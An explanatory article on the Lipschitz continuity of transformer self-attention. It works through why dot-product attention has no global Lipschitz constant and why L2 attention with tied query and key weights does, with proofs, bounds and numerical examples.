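# L2 self-attention and dot-product attention: Lipschitz continuity and what it means for robustness

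## What is a Lipschitz constant, and what does an attention layer compute?

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its rate of change is limited by some number K, called a Lipschitz constant: moving any input by some distance moves the output by at most K times that distance. Self-attention is the layer that mixes information between parts of the input in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that the standard form, which compares parts of the input by their dot products, has no such K over all inputs. It also proves that a variant that compares them by squared distance does have one, provided it uses the same matrix for both sides of the comparison.

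Lipschitz constants have practical uses. If a classifier has a small K, a tiny change to its input cannot change its scores much, and this sometimes makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer. K also appears in bounds on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. And a layer of the form x + f(x) is invertible whenever f has a constant below 1, which is useful for building generative models out of invertible layers. Before 2021, work on these constants had mostly dealt with fully connected and convolutional networks, which alternate linear maps with a fixed function of one variable. Attention has a different structure, and as Kim and colleagues pointed out, nobody had analysed its Lipschitz constant, so nobody knew whether a transformer could be used for any of these purposes.

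### The definition, and the choice of norm

A function f is Lipschitz if some K satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant of f, written Lip(f). The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and shrinks towards 0 on either side, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The exponential function has no Lipschitz constant, even though it has derivatives of every order. It rises by about 1.7 between 0 and 1 and by about 37,800 between 10 and 11, and for any K, it eventually becomes steeper than K. Kim and colleagues also give the example of √|x|, which has no Lipschitz constant because it becomes steep without limit as x approaches 0.

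The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the length of a vector. Two norms matter for attention. The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ∞-norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. An attention layer receives N vectors of D numbers each, called tokens, and the norm of this input covers all N × D numbers at once. Adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 numbers makes a change of length 0.01 in the ∞-norm and length 1 in the 2-norm. For n numbers, the two lengths never differ by more than a factor of √n, so a function that is Lipschitz in one norm is Lipschitz in the other. But the Lipschitz constants can differ greatly, and for long sequences they often do.

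### Computing a constant from derivatives

Checking every pair of inputs is hopeless, and derivatives give a way round it. The Jacobian J(x) of a function with several inputs and outputs is the matrix of all its partial derivatives at x. It is the linear map that best imitates the function close to x. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Kim and colleagues rely on a standard theorem: for a differentiable Lipschitz function, the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's norm,

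Lip(f) = sup ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs x.

This holds because a move from x to x′ can be split into small steps along a straight line. Each step changes the output by at most the step's length times the Jacobian's norm at that point, so the total change is at most the largest norm along the line times the distance from x to x′. Conversely, if a step in the worst direction is short enough, the ratio of output change to step length is as close as one likes to the norm at the starting point. So to show that a function is *not* Lipschitz, it is enough to find inputs at which the Jacobian's norm grows without limit.

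A linear map x ↦ Wx has the same Jacobian, W, everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is the norm of W. In the 2-norm this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W, and in the ∞-norm it is the largest row sum of absolute values. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the spectral norm is about 2.41 and the largest row sum is 3. Row sums are easy to compute. For the spectral norm of a large matrix, practitioners usually use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by WᵀW until it lines up with the direction that W stretches most. Kim and colleagues note that power iteration approaches the true value from below, so the result is not an upper bound, however close it gets.

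For layers applied one after another there is the product rule,

Lip(g ∘ h) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(h),

because h stretches a change by at most Lip(h) and g then stretches the result by at most Lip(g). A fully connected network whose activation functions have constants of at most 1 therefore has a constant no larger than the product of its weight matrices' norms. A similar rule holds for sums. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field, prove both and draw the consequence for skip connections, the x + f(x) layers found all over transformers: the constant is at most 1 + Lip(f).

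These rules always give a valid upper bound, but it can be larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product rule gives a bound of 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is loose for real networks for a similar reason, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Computing the exact constant instead is NP-hard, even for fully connected networks.

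### Global and local constants

The constant K is *global* because it holds for all inputs. Often we know more about where the inputs lie, and can use a constant that holds only there. For example, x² has no global constant because its slope, 2x, is unbounded, but between −R and R the slope is at most 2R in size, so 2R is a Lipschitz constant on that interval. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) defines the local Lipschitz constant at an input as the norm of the Jacobian at that input, and the constant on a region by comparing only pairs of inputs inside it.

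On a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the constant equals the largest local constant found there. (Castin and colleagues state this for any open connected region, which is slightly too generous. In a C-shaped region a function can climb gently along the C and still take very different values at the two tips, which may lie close together. Balls are convex, so for inputs of limited size the point does no harm.)

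When layers with local Lipschitz constants are stacked, each constant applies only if the previous layer's output stays inside the region where that constant holds. Global constants don't require this check. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies an architecture whose fully connected layers are globally Lipschitz but whose attention layers are only locally Lipschitz, so the definition of an attention layer has to include its input and output regions.

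### What an attention layer computes

The N tokens are the rows x₁, …, x_N of a matrix X. A single attention head has three learned matrices, W^Q, W^K and W^V. Multiplying a token by these matrices gives its query, key and value, which are shorter vectors than the token. The layer then works in three steps.

First, for each pair of tokens i and j, it takes the dot product of the query of i with the key of j and divides by the square root of the query's length. The result is the attention score of the pair. Next, for each token i, it passes the N scores in row i through the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

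softmax(s)_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

This yields N positive weights that sum to 1. Finally, the output for token i is the average of all the values under those weights. In matrix form, with H heads whose queries, keys and values each have D/H numbers,

DP(X) = P X W^V, where P = softmax( X W^Q (X W^K)ᵀ / √(D/H) ),

and the softmax acts on each row separately. A multi-head layer runs H such heads side by side, each with its own matrices, joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, W^O. Since the whole is a linear combination of the heads, a constant for every head gives a constant for the layer. Models that generate text use a masked version, in which the average for token i covers only tokens 1 to i.

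In a small example, one attention head receives three tokens, x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (1, 1). All the learned matrices are the identity, so the queries, keys and values equal the tokens. The divisor is √2.

| Token | Dot products with x₁, x₂, x₃ | Weights after scaling and softmax | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 0.401, 0.198, 0.401 | (0.802, 0.599) |
| x₂ = (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.198, 0.401, 0.401 | (0.599, 0.802) |
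| x₃ = (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2 | 0.248, 0.248, 0.503 | (0.752, 0.752) |

Each output is a weighted average of the three tokens, so it lies inside the triangle they span. More generally, when W^V is the identity, averaging can move tokens closer together but cannot move any of them outside their convex hull.

### The constant of softmax

The one non-linear function in the layer is softmax. If p is the vector of weights that it returns, its Jacobian is

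J = diag(p) − p pᵀ,

a matrix with p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j everywhere else. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others, and the effect fades when the weight is already near 0 or 1.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is exactly 1/2 in every p-norm, although much of the literature took it to be 1. The proof bounds the norm of the Jacobian. The absolute values in row i add up to p_i(1 − p_i) plus p_i times the sum of the other weights, which equals 2p_i(1 − p_i). This is at most 1/2, with equality when p_i = 1/2, so the constant in the ∞-norm is 1/2. Because the matrix is symmetric, its columns have the same sums, and the constant in the 1-norm is also 1/2. An interpolation inequality extends the bound to every p-norm in between.

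For the 2-norm, we can also derive the bound from variance. For any vector v, vᵀJv is the variance of a random variable that takes the value v_i with probability p_i. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the squared range is at most 2‖v‖², so vᵀJv is at most ‖v‖²/2, which again gives a bound of 1/2.

The upper bound is older than Nair's paper. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) already contains a lemma to that effect. Nair's addition is the coverage of all the norms and the proof that nothing smaller will do. This second part has some practical weight, because an earlier paper on certified transformers had reported 1/4. A constant that is too large merely makes a guarantee weaker than it could be, whereas one that is too small makes the guarantee false. (1/4 is the largest value that any single entry of the Jacobian can take.)

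For norms strictly between the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, and with more than two scores, the norm of softmax's Jacobian approaches 1/2 but never reaches it. Reaching it would require two weights of exactly 1/2 and the rest exactly 0, and an exponential is never 0. In the third row of the table, where the weights are 0.248, 0.248 and 0.503, the Jacobian's norm is 0.49998 in the ∞-norm and 0.375 in the 2-norm.

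Trained models produce some attention scores at which the function is nearly as steep as it can be. Nair took the attention scores that GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B compute on 100 prompts from a common-sense reasoning test, made small random changes to them, and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. The largest ratio was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3. These are maxima over a very large number of score vectors, so they are a poor guide to the ratio for a typical one.

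### Tame parts, and two multiplications

The maps to queries, keys and values are linear and have finite Lipschitz constants. Softmax has constant 1/2. If the attention weights were fixed, the averaging step would also be linear, with a constant of 1 in the ∞-norm and at most √N in the 2-norm, where the worst case is every token putting all its weight on the same token. But we can't get the Lipschitz constant of attention by multiplying these numbers together, because the weights depend on the input.

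The product rule covers only functions applied one after another, and attention also multiplies functions of the input by each other. Such a product may have no global Lipschitz constant even when each factor has one. For example, the function x has constant 1, but x times x has no global constant. Attention multiplies in two places. First, a score is the product of a query and a key, which both depend on X, so the scores are quadratic in the input. Doubling the three tokens in the example quadruples every score and changes the weights for the third token from 0.248, 0.248 and 0.503 to 0.053, 0.053 and 0.894. Second, the output is the product of the weights P and the values, which also both depend on X. When X changes a little, PX changes by P times the change in X, plus the change in P times X. The second term contains the tokens themselves as a factor, and nothing in the definition limits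 how large they are.

This alone does not rule out a global Lipschitz constant, because softmax flattens out. A quadratic inside a function that levels off can have a bounded slope. For example, the slope of tanh(x²) never exceeds 1.12, because tanh is nearly flat by the time x² grows steep. Attention has a global Lipschitz constant only if softmax flattens quickly enough, at every input, to cancel the growth of both the scores and the values.

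## Why is dot-product attention not Lipschitz?

Softmax does not flatten quickly enough to bound the slope of dot-product attention. An attention score is a product of two separate inputs, since one token supplies the query and another supplies the key. The function tanh(xy) has the same problem. Its slope in the x direction is y at x = 0, where tanh is steepest, and y can be arbitrarily large. The slope of tanh(x²) is bounded, but only because both factors are the same number.

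Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant in any p-norm, from the 1-norm to the ∞-norm, as long as its weight matrices are not zero. This is unusual for a common network component. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, states that every feed-forward network built from standard layers is Lipschitz, but makes an exception for attention.

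### The proof in one dimension

The proof is easiest to follow for a single head whose tokens are single numbers, so D = H = 1. The value and output matrices then just multiply by fixed numbers, and we can leave them out. The output for token i is

f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, with P_ij = exp(a x_i x_j) / Σ_k exp(a x_i x_k),

where a = W^K W^Q is a non-zero number. Kim and colleagues look at one entry of the Jacobian, J_ii, which is the rate at which output i changes when token i moves. One entry is enough, because the norm of a matrix is at least as large as any of its entries, in every p-norm. If J_ii can grow without limit, so can the norm.

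Token i affects f_i in three ways. It is one of the numbers in the average, it supplies the query for all the scores in row i, and it supplies the key for its score with itself. Differentiating gives one term for each:

J_ii = P_ii + a XᵀP^(i)X + a P_ii x_i (x_i − f_i).

The middle term is the important one. P^(i) is the Jacobian of softmax, diag(p) − p pᵀ, with p set to the weights in row i. Suppose x_i rises by a small amount ε. Through the query, the score of the pair (i, j) rises by a x_j ε, so the changes in the scores are proportional to the tokens. Softmax turns these into changes in the weights, a P^(i)X ε. The layer then uses the new weights to average the tokens, which brings in X a second time. Written out,

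XᵀP^(i)X = Σ_j P_ij x_j² − (Σ_j P_ij x_j)².

This is the variance of the tokens under the weights in row i, so J_ii is large when token i splits its attention between tokens that are far apart.

For most inputs with large tokens, it doesn't. If x_i is not zero, then moving the other tokens apart also moves their scores apart, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, and the variance shrinks. Kim and colleagues get round this by setting x_i = 0. Every score in row i is now 0 wherever the other tokens are, so every weight is 1/N. The last term of J_ii contains x_i as a factor and disappears, which leaves

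J_ii = 1/N + a · Var(x₁, …, x_N),

with equal weight on each token in the variance. Nothing limits this variance. Multiplying all the tokens by 10 keeps x_i at 0 and makes the variance 100 times larger. The norm of the Jacobian therefore has no upper limit, and no K can work for all inputs. (If a is negative, J_ii heads for minus infinity instead, which is just as bad.)

### Tokens at 0, t and −t

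Take three tokens, 0, t and −t, with a = 1. The first token gives weight 1/3 to each, and its output is their mean, 0. The variance is 2t²/3, so

J₁₁ = 2t²/3 + 1/3.

This equals 1 at t = 1, 67 at t = 10 and about 6,667 at t = 100.

We can check the figure of 67 without calculus. If the first token moves from 0 to 0.01 while the other two stay at 10 and −10, its scores become 0.0001, 0.1 and −0.1, and the weights become 0.332, 0.367 and 0.301. The output moves from 0 to 0.669, which is 66.9 times as far as the token moved. The table repeats this step of 0.01 for other values of t.

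| t | Slope at 0 (J₁₁) | Output after moving the first token to 0.01 | Output change divided by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0100 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.669 | 66.9 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 57.5 | 5,752 |
| 1,000 | 666,667 | 999.95 | 99,995 |

In the lower rows, the ratio is smaller than the slope. At t = 1,000 it is less than a sixth of J₁₁, because a step of 0.01 moves the first token from the steep part of the curve to the flat part.

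To see how wide the steep region is, call the first token x. When t is large and x is small, its output is close to

t · 2 sinh(xt) / (1 + 2 cosh(xt)).

Apart from the factor t in front, this depends only on the product xt. Making t ten times larger therefore makes the same S-shaped curve ten times taller and ten times narrower. Each change makes the curve ten times steeper, so its peak slope grows as t². The slope falls to half its peak at about x = 1.27/t, which is 0.127 when t is 10 and 0.0127 when t is 100.

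*Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) analyses a variant of attention in which each token gives weight only to the tokens before it, not to itself. The formula is simpler in this variant. If x comes after t and −t, its output is t · tanh(xt). This is the function from the start of the section with one more factor of t, and its slope at x = 0 is t².

A slope of 67 does not mean that moving the first token by 1 moves its output by 67, because an output cannot leave the convex hull of the tokens. With t = 10, the output is 5.76 when the first token reaches 0.1, 9.92 when it reaches 0.5 and just under 10 when it reaches 1. In general, if all the tokens lie between −R and R, no change that keeps them there can move an output by more than 2R, however steep the function is along the way. (The value and output matrices then rescale this.)

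That helps if R is small, but it doesn't give a finite global constant, because 2R grows with the tokens. In the last row of the table, a change of 0.01 moves the output by almost 1,000.

### Tokens with more than one dimension

For tokens that are vectors, J_ii is a D × D block of the Jacobian rather than a single number. Let A = W^K(W^Q)ᵀ/√(D/H), so that the score of the pair (i, j) is x_jᵀA x_i. Kim and colleagues obtain

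J_ii = P_ii (x_i − f_i) x_iᵀAᵀ + XᵀP^(i)X A + P_ii I.

These are the same three terms, but XᵀP^(i)X is now the covariance matrix of the tokens under the weights in row i, with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal. Setting x_i to zero again makes the weights uniform, and the block reduces to the covariance matrix times A, plus I/N. The variances are again unbounded.

Multiplying by a nonzero matrix A cannot cancel this growth. If all the tokens are multiples c_j u of a fixed vector u, their covariance matrix is Var(c) u uᵀ, and its product with A is Var(c) u (Aᵀu)ᵀ. Since A is nonzero, we can choose u so that Aᵀu is also nonzero, and the product then grows in proportion to Var(c).

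With vectors, the slope can be arbitrarily large even at a nonzero token. Let A be the identity and take the tokens (s, 0), (s, t) and (s, −t), for any s. The dot product of the first token with each of the three is s², so the scores tie and the weights are all 1/3. The second coordinate of the first output then has slope 2t²/3 + 1/3 with respect to the second coordinate of the first token. This is the same slope as in one dimension, but here the first token can have any length. The construction needs a tie between the scores of tokens that lie far apart. Such ties are rare among inputs with large tokens, but a global Lipschitz constant must hold for them too.

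Masked dot-product attention is not Lipschitz either. If we put the zero token last, its average still covers the whole sequence, so the same calculation applies.

Kim and colleagues extend the result from one head to several by noting that a multi-head layer is a linear combination of its heads. The argument holds except for special weights. For example, two identical heads with opposite output matrices cancel, so the layer always outputs zero and is therefore Lipschitz. Their condition that no weight matrix is zero doesn't exclude this case, though there is no reason to expect training to produce it.

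### Bias terms

Many transformers add constants, called bias terms, to the queries and keys. These don't make dot-product attention Lipschitz, even though the proof relies on a query of zero and a zero token no longer has a zero query once they are added.

A bias b on the keys has no effect on the output of attention. It adds the dot product of query i with b to every score in row i, and this shift doesn't change the softmax because the factor it introduces cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* that removing a layer's key bias has no effect, and confirmed this in experiments on language modelling, understanding and generation. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) likewise lists key biases among the parameters that an attention layer never needs.

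A bias on the queries does change the function, but it only moves the steep point. Kim and colleagues choose the token x_i so that its query with the bias, x_iᵀW^Q + b^Q, is zero. Such a token exists whenever W^Q has full rank, as almost every matrix does. The attention weights are then uniform again, and the variance is again unbounded. In the one-dimensional example, with W^Q and W^K equal to 1 and a query bias of 1, the steep point moves from 0 to −1. The tokens −1, 10 and −10 give J₁₁ = 67.2, slightly more than the 67 without the bias.

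### Searching for steep inputs

Kim and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically. They froze the weights of a trained dot-product attention layer and optimised the input X with Adam to increase the ∞-norm of the Jacobian. The norm kept increasing, with oscillations that they attributed to the optimiser's momentum.

A search like this cannot distinguish growth without limit from growth towards some very high ceiling, so the proof has to carry the claim, and Kim and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It does show that the weights of a trained layer offer no obvious protection, and that ordinary gradient methods can find steeper and steeper inputs. (Under L2 attention with tied weights, the slope at the tokens 0, t and −t stays bounded and approaches 1 as t grows.)

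### The cause is token size, and length is not

Some later work gets the reason for the theorem wrong. In their review's discussion of transformers, Luo and colleagues write that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz because its constant depends on the sequence length, which is unbounded. Elsewhere they attribute the problem to the sequence length and the input norm together, as does *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026).

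But the theorem holds at every fixed length of two or more. With only two tokens, 0 and t, and a = 1, the first token gives each a weight of 1/2 and

J₁₁ = t²/4 + 1/2,

which is 25.5 at t = 10 and about 2,500 at t = 100. The sequence never gets longer. Only a length of one is safe: softmax of a single score is always 1, so f returns the token unchanged and has constant 1.

If one of N tokens is at 0 and the others are split equally between 1 and −1, the variance is (N − 1)/N. Adding 1/N gives J₁₁ = 1 for every odd N ≥ 3, so in this arrangement, where token size is fixed, J₁₁ does not grow with the length of the sequence.

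This is not a lucky choice of entry or of input. The other entries in row i of the Jacobian are

J_ij = P_ij + a P_ij x_i (x_j − f_i).

If every token lies between −R and R, the variance is at most R², and the average distance of the tokens from f_i, under the weights in row i, is at most R. The absolute values in row i of the Jacobian therefore sum to at most 1 + 2|a|R². So one-dimensional dot-product attention on bounded tokens has a finite Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm, and this bound does not depend on N.

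In the 2-norm, the sequence length N does affect the Lipschitz constant. For tokens of norm at most R, Castin and colleagues bound the constant by √N times a factor that depends on R and the weights. This bound is finite for each N, and they also give a bound for very long sequences that does not depend on N. They describe the theorem of Kim and colleagues as a lower bound that grows with R², which matches the t² growth in the examples.

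The proof with x_i = 0 shows that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz by giving inputs at which it is arbitrarily steep. Luo and colleagues may be reading too much into an upper bound when they argue that attention cannot be Lipschitz because the known bound on its constant grows with the length and norm of the input. A growing upper bound doesn't prove this, since the bound may be loose.

Luo and colleagues note that the bound for L2 attention depends on the sequence length but not on the input norm, and they still count L2 attention as the Lipschitz version. So the difference between dot-product attention and L2 attention cannot be whether a single Lipschitz constant K works for sequences of every length.

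Kim and colleagues state in the abstract of the original paper that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz "for unbounded input domain". Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*, written at about the same time, derived Lipschitz estimates for tokens in a bounded set and cited Kim and colleagues for the unbounded case. More recently, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) attributes the lack of a Lipschitz constant to inputs whose norm diverges, and *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that attention on sequences of fixed length is Lipschitz when the tokens come from a compact (closed and bounded) set.

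Limiting the size of the tokens makes the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention finite at any given length. Without that limit, restricting a model to short inputs would not help, because the constant is infinite even at two tokens.

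## Why is L2 attention Lipschitz, and under what conditions?

Under dot-product attention, a token at zero gives every token the same score, however far apart they lie. Kim and colleagues wanted scores that respond to the position of the other tokens in all cases, so they replaced the dot product with a distance. In L2 attention the score of the pair (i, j) is

−‖x_iᵀW^Q − x_jᵀW^K‖² / √(D/H),

the negative squared Euclidean distance between the query of i and the key of j, with the same divisor as before. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights P_ij, and a token gives the most weight to the keys nearest to its query.

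The exponential of a negative squared distance is a Gaussian bell curve, a common measure of similarity in statistics. Kim and colleagues keep softmax's division by the row total because sequences vary in length.

Replacing the dot-product score with one based on L2 distance makes the layer Lipschitz only if queries and keys also share one matrix, the values pass through an extra matrix, and no mask stops a token from attending to itself.

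### Squared distances from matrix products

Dot-product attention is fast because one matrix product gives all N² scores at once. L2 attention can use the same product. Write q_i for the query of token i and k_j for the key of token j. Then

‖q_i − k_j‖² = ‖q_i‖² − 2 q_i·k_j + ‖k_j‖².

The middle term is the dot product, and the other two need only the length of each query and each key. Speed differed too little to matter in a five-layer language-modelling test, where Kim and colleagues measured 110 seconds per pass over the training data for dot-product attention, 115 for L2 attention with untied weights and 108 with tied weights.

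The expansion also shows how closely the two kinds of attention are related. Softmax cancels ‖q_i‖² because it is the same for every score in row i. Ignoring the divisor, this leaves 2 q_i·k_j − ‖k_j‖², which is twice the dot product minus a penalty for long keys. With tokens 0, t and −t, a query from token 0 has a dot product of 0 with every key. The penalty breaks this tie by subtracting t² from the scores for t and −t but nothing from the score for 0.

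This example again uses the tokens x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (1, 1), with identity matrices and a divisor of √2.

| Token | Squared distances to x₁, x₂, x₃ | L2 weights | Dot-product weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0, 2, 1 | 0.576, 0.140, 0.284 | 0.401, 0.198, 0.401 |
| x₂ | 2, 0, 1 | 0.140, 0.576, 0.284 | 0.198, 0.401, 0.401 |
| x₃ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.248, 0.248, 0.503 | 0.248, 0.248, 0.503 |

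Under dot-product attention, x₁ gives x₃ as much weight as it gives itself, because x₃ is longer. Under L2 attention it favours itself.

When the query and key weights are tied, each token's query and key are the same vector, so its score with itself is 0 and no other score can be higher. The scores also depend only on the differences between tokens, so adding the same vector to every token leaves the attention weights unchanged.

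### The Jacobian with tied weights

We start again with a single head whose tokens are scalars. With W^Q = W^K = w and a = w², the score of the pair (i, j) is −a(x_i − x_j)². As before, f_i is the average of the tokens, weighted by row i of the attention matrix.

If token i moves up by a small amount ε, its score with token j changes by 2a(x_j − x_i)ε. The part that contains x_i is the same for every j, so softmax ignores it. The scores might as well have changed by 2a x_j ε, which is exactly twice the change under dot-product attention. The rest of the derivation is the same as for dot products, and it gives

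J_ii = P_ii + 2a · Var(x₁, …, x_N),

where the variance uses the weights in row i. For a different token j,

J_ij = P_ij + 2a P_ij (x_j − f_i)(x_i − x_j).

At first sight this is no improvement. The variance of the tokens was the source of the trouble in dot-product attention, and here it appears with a factor of 2 in front. (One term has gone. Dot-product attention also had a P_ii x_i(x_i − f_i), which came from token i changing its score with itself. Under tied weights that score is stuck at 0.)

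L2 and dot-product attention differ in the weights that go into the variance. In L2 attention, a token at distance z from token i has exp(−az²) times token i's own weight. That weight multiplies the squared distance, z², in the variance, but exp(−az²) shrinks far faster than z² grows, so a very distant token adds almost nothing.

The tokens 0, t and −t show this. With a = 1, the first token gives itself weight 1/(1 + 2exp(−t²)), and its slope is

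J₁₁ = (1 + 4t² exp(−t²)) / (1 + 2 exp(−t²)).

| t | Weight of the first token on itself | Variance | J₁₁, L2 attention | J₁₁, dot-product attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.424 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 1.35 | 0.756 | 0.445 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.965 | 0.141 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | 0.002 | 1.004 | 6.33 |
| 10 | 1.000 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.000 | 67 |

For small t, L2 attention is steeper than dot-product attention because of the factor of 2. Its slope peaks at about 1.65 near t = 1.35 and then falls back to 1. By t = 10, the first token no longer attends to the others, so its output equals its input. Moving that token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output to 0.01 under L2 attention, compared with 0.669 under dot-product attention.

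### A bound on the variance

An example with three tokens in a symmetrical pattern doesn't show how large the variance can be for other inputs. Many tokens at a moderate distance may each have a small weight but a large combined weight, which could make the variance greater than in the table. Lemma F.2, the central lemma of Kim and colleagues, bounds the variance for every input.

To keep the formulas short, let y_j be the query of token j divided by the fourth root of D/H. The score of the pair (i, j) is then −‖y_i − y_j‖². Write u_j for the squared distance ‖y_j − y_i‖². The lemma states that

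Σ_j P_ij u_j ≤ c, where c is the positive number with c · exp(c + 1) = N − 1.

The average squared distance from token i to the other tokens, weighted by token i's attention weights, is at most c. The variance of the y's is also at most c, because variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean is the point that minimizes this average.

Kim and colleagues prove the lemma by setting the derivatives of the average to zero. There is also a shorter way. Written out, the average is

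Σ u_j exp(−u_j) / (1 + Σ exp(−u_j)),

where both sums run over the tokens other than i. The 1 in the denominator is token i itself, at distance zero. Multiplying out, the average is at most c exactly when

Σ (u_j − c) exp(−u_j) ≤ c.

Each term on the left depends on only one distance. The function (u − c)exp(−u) rises to its maximum of exp(−(c + 1)) at u = c + 1 and then decays towards zero. There are N − 1 terms, so the left side is at most (N − 1)exp(−(c + 1)). This equals c by the definition of c, which completes the proof.

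It also shows which inputs are the worst. The average reaches c when all the other tokens lie at the same squared distance, c + 1. For N = 3, c is about 0.463. The tokens 0, t and −t reach this variance at t² = 1.463, or t = 1.21, so the lemma gives the true maximum here. (J₁₁ peaks slightly later, at 1.35, because it also includes the weight of the first token on itself, which is still rising.)

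The value of c grows with the number of tokens, N, because the small weights of many distant tokens can add up to the same share that fewer tokens would hold from closer in. But each token's weight falls exponentially as it moves away, so c grows more slowly than the logarithm of N. The lemma does not involve the size of the tokens.

### From the variance to the whole layer

The layer has N × D inputs and N × D outputs, so we need to bound the norm of its whole Jacobian, not just J_ii.

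For tokens with D dimensions, let A = W^Q(W^Q)ᵀ/√(D/H). The diagonal blocks of the Jacobian of PX are

J_ii = 2XᵀP^(i)X A + P_ii I,

and the other blocks are

J_ij = 2P_ij (x_j − f_i)(x_i − x_j)ᵀA + P_ij I.

The matrix XᵀP^(i)X is the covariance matrix of the tokens, but the lemma limits the spread of the y's. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply the output of each head by A, so that the head computes PXA rather than PX. The Jacobian then has a factor of W^Q on both sides of the tokens' covariance matrix, and the product is the covariance matrix of the y's.

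The bound in the 2-norm takes three steps. First, the norm of a covariance matrix is at most the sum of the variances on its diagonal, and by the lemma this sum is at most c.

The next terms describe how token i's output changes with the other tokens. Each is the distance from y_j to the average of the y's multiplied by the distance from y_j to y_i. The lemma bounds the average square of each distance by c, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted sum of these products is also at most √c · √c = c.

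Each of the two parts has a factor of 2 in front of it, which makes 4c in total. The remaining terms, P_ij A, add up to at most the norm of A, because the weights in a row sum to 1. The norm of A is ‖W^Q‖²/√(D/H), and so the part of the Jacobian that belongs to one output token has norm at most

(4c + 1) ‖W^Q‖² / √(D/H).

Finally we stack the parts for all N output tokens, which multiplies the bound by at most √N.

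In the ∞-norm the last step is free, because placing more rows below the first ones does not raise the largest row sum. For a layer F with H heads, the two results are

Lip_∞(F) ≤ (4c + 1/√(D/H)) · max_h ‖W^{Q,h}‖_∞ ‖(W^{Q,h})ᵀ‖_∞ · max_h ‖(W^{V,h})ᵀ‖_∞ · ‖(W^O)ᵀ‖_∞

and

Lip₂(F) ≤ √N (4c + 1)/√(D/H) · √(Σ_h ‖W^{Q,h}‖₂⁴ ‖W^{V,h}‖₂²) · ‖W^O‖₂.

Both contain the weights and the sequence length, and neither contains the tokens. Once the weights and N are fixed, one number limits the slope at every input, which is what the definition of a global Lipschitz constant demands. How large that number is in practice is a separate matter. The weights enter with real force, since doubling W^Q multiplies both bounds by four. (In the second bound, Kim and colleagues print the square of ‖W^{Q,h}‖₂ under the root. Their own proof gives the fourth power, because it squares a bound for each head that already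 contains ‖W^{Q,h}‖₂².)

### Queries and keys must share a matrix

The proof relies on the 1 in the denominator, which is token i's weight on itself at distance zero. If W^Q and W^K differ, a token's key no longer equals its query, so this term is not 1.

A small example shows how much this matters. Let D = 1, W^Q = 2 and W^K = 1, and take the two tokens t and 3t. The query of the first token is 2t. The keys are t and 3t, one on each side of the query and equally far from it, so both weights are 1/2 for every t. The rate at which the first output changes when the second token moves is

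J₁₂ = 1/2 − t².

At t = 10 this is −99.5. Moving the second token from 30 to 30.01 lowers the first output from 20 to about 19.01, a change about 99 times the size of the move. Distance-based scores can tie just as dot products can, and again the tied tokens are far apart.

Kim and colleagues prove the general case in their Lemma F.1, for any W^K of full column rank and any W^Q different from it. Since the matrices differ, we can find a token i whose query and key are different vectors. Call the gap between them g = q_i − k_i. Scaling the token up makes g as long as we like. Now place the keys of all the other tokens at q_i + g, on the far side of the query. (Full column rank guarantees that some token has this key.) All N keys are then at the same distance from the query, every weight is 1/N, and the Jacobian block J_ij, expressed in terms of keys, contains the term

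−4/(N²√(D/H)) · g gᵀ.

This grows with the square of the gap, and the gap has no limit. (The coefficient that Kim and colleagues print is larger by a factor of N − 1. The two agree for N = 2, and the conclusion is the same for any N.)

The condition on the rank of W^K excludes some degenerate cases in which the layer is Lipschitz even with untied weights. For instance, if W^K is zero, every key is zero, so every attention weight is 1/N whatever the query, and the layer averages the tokens.

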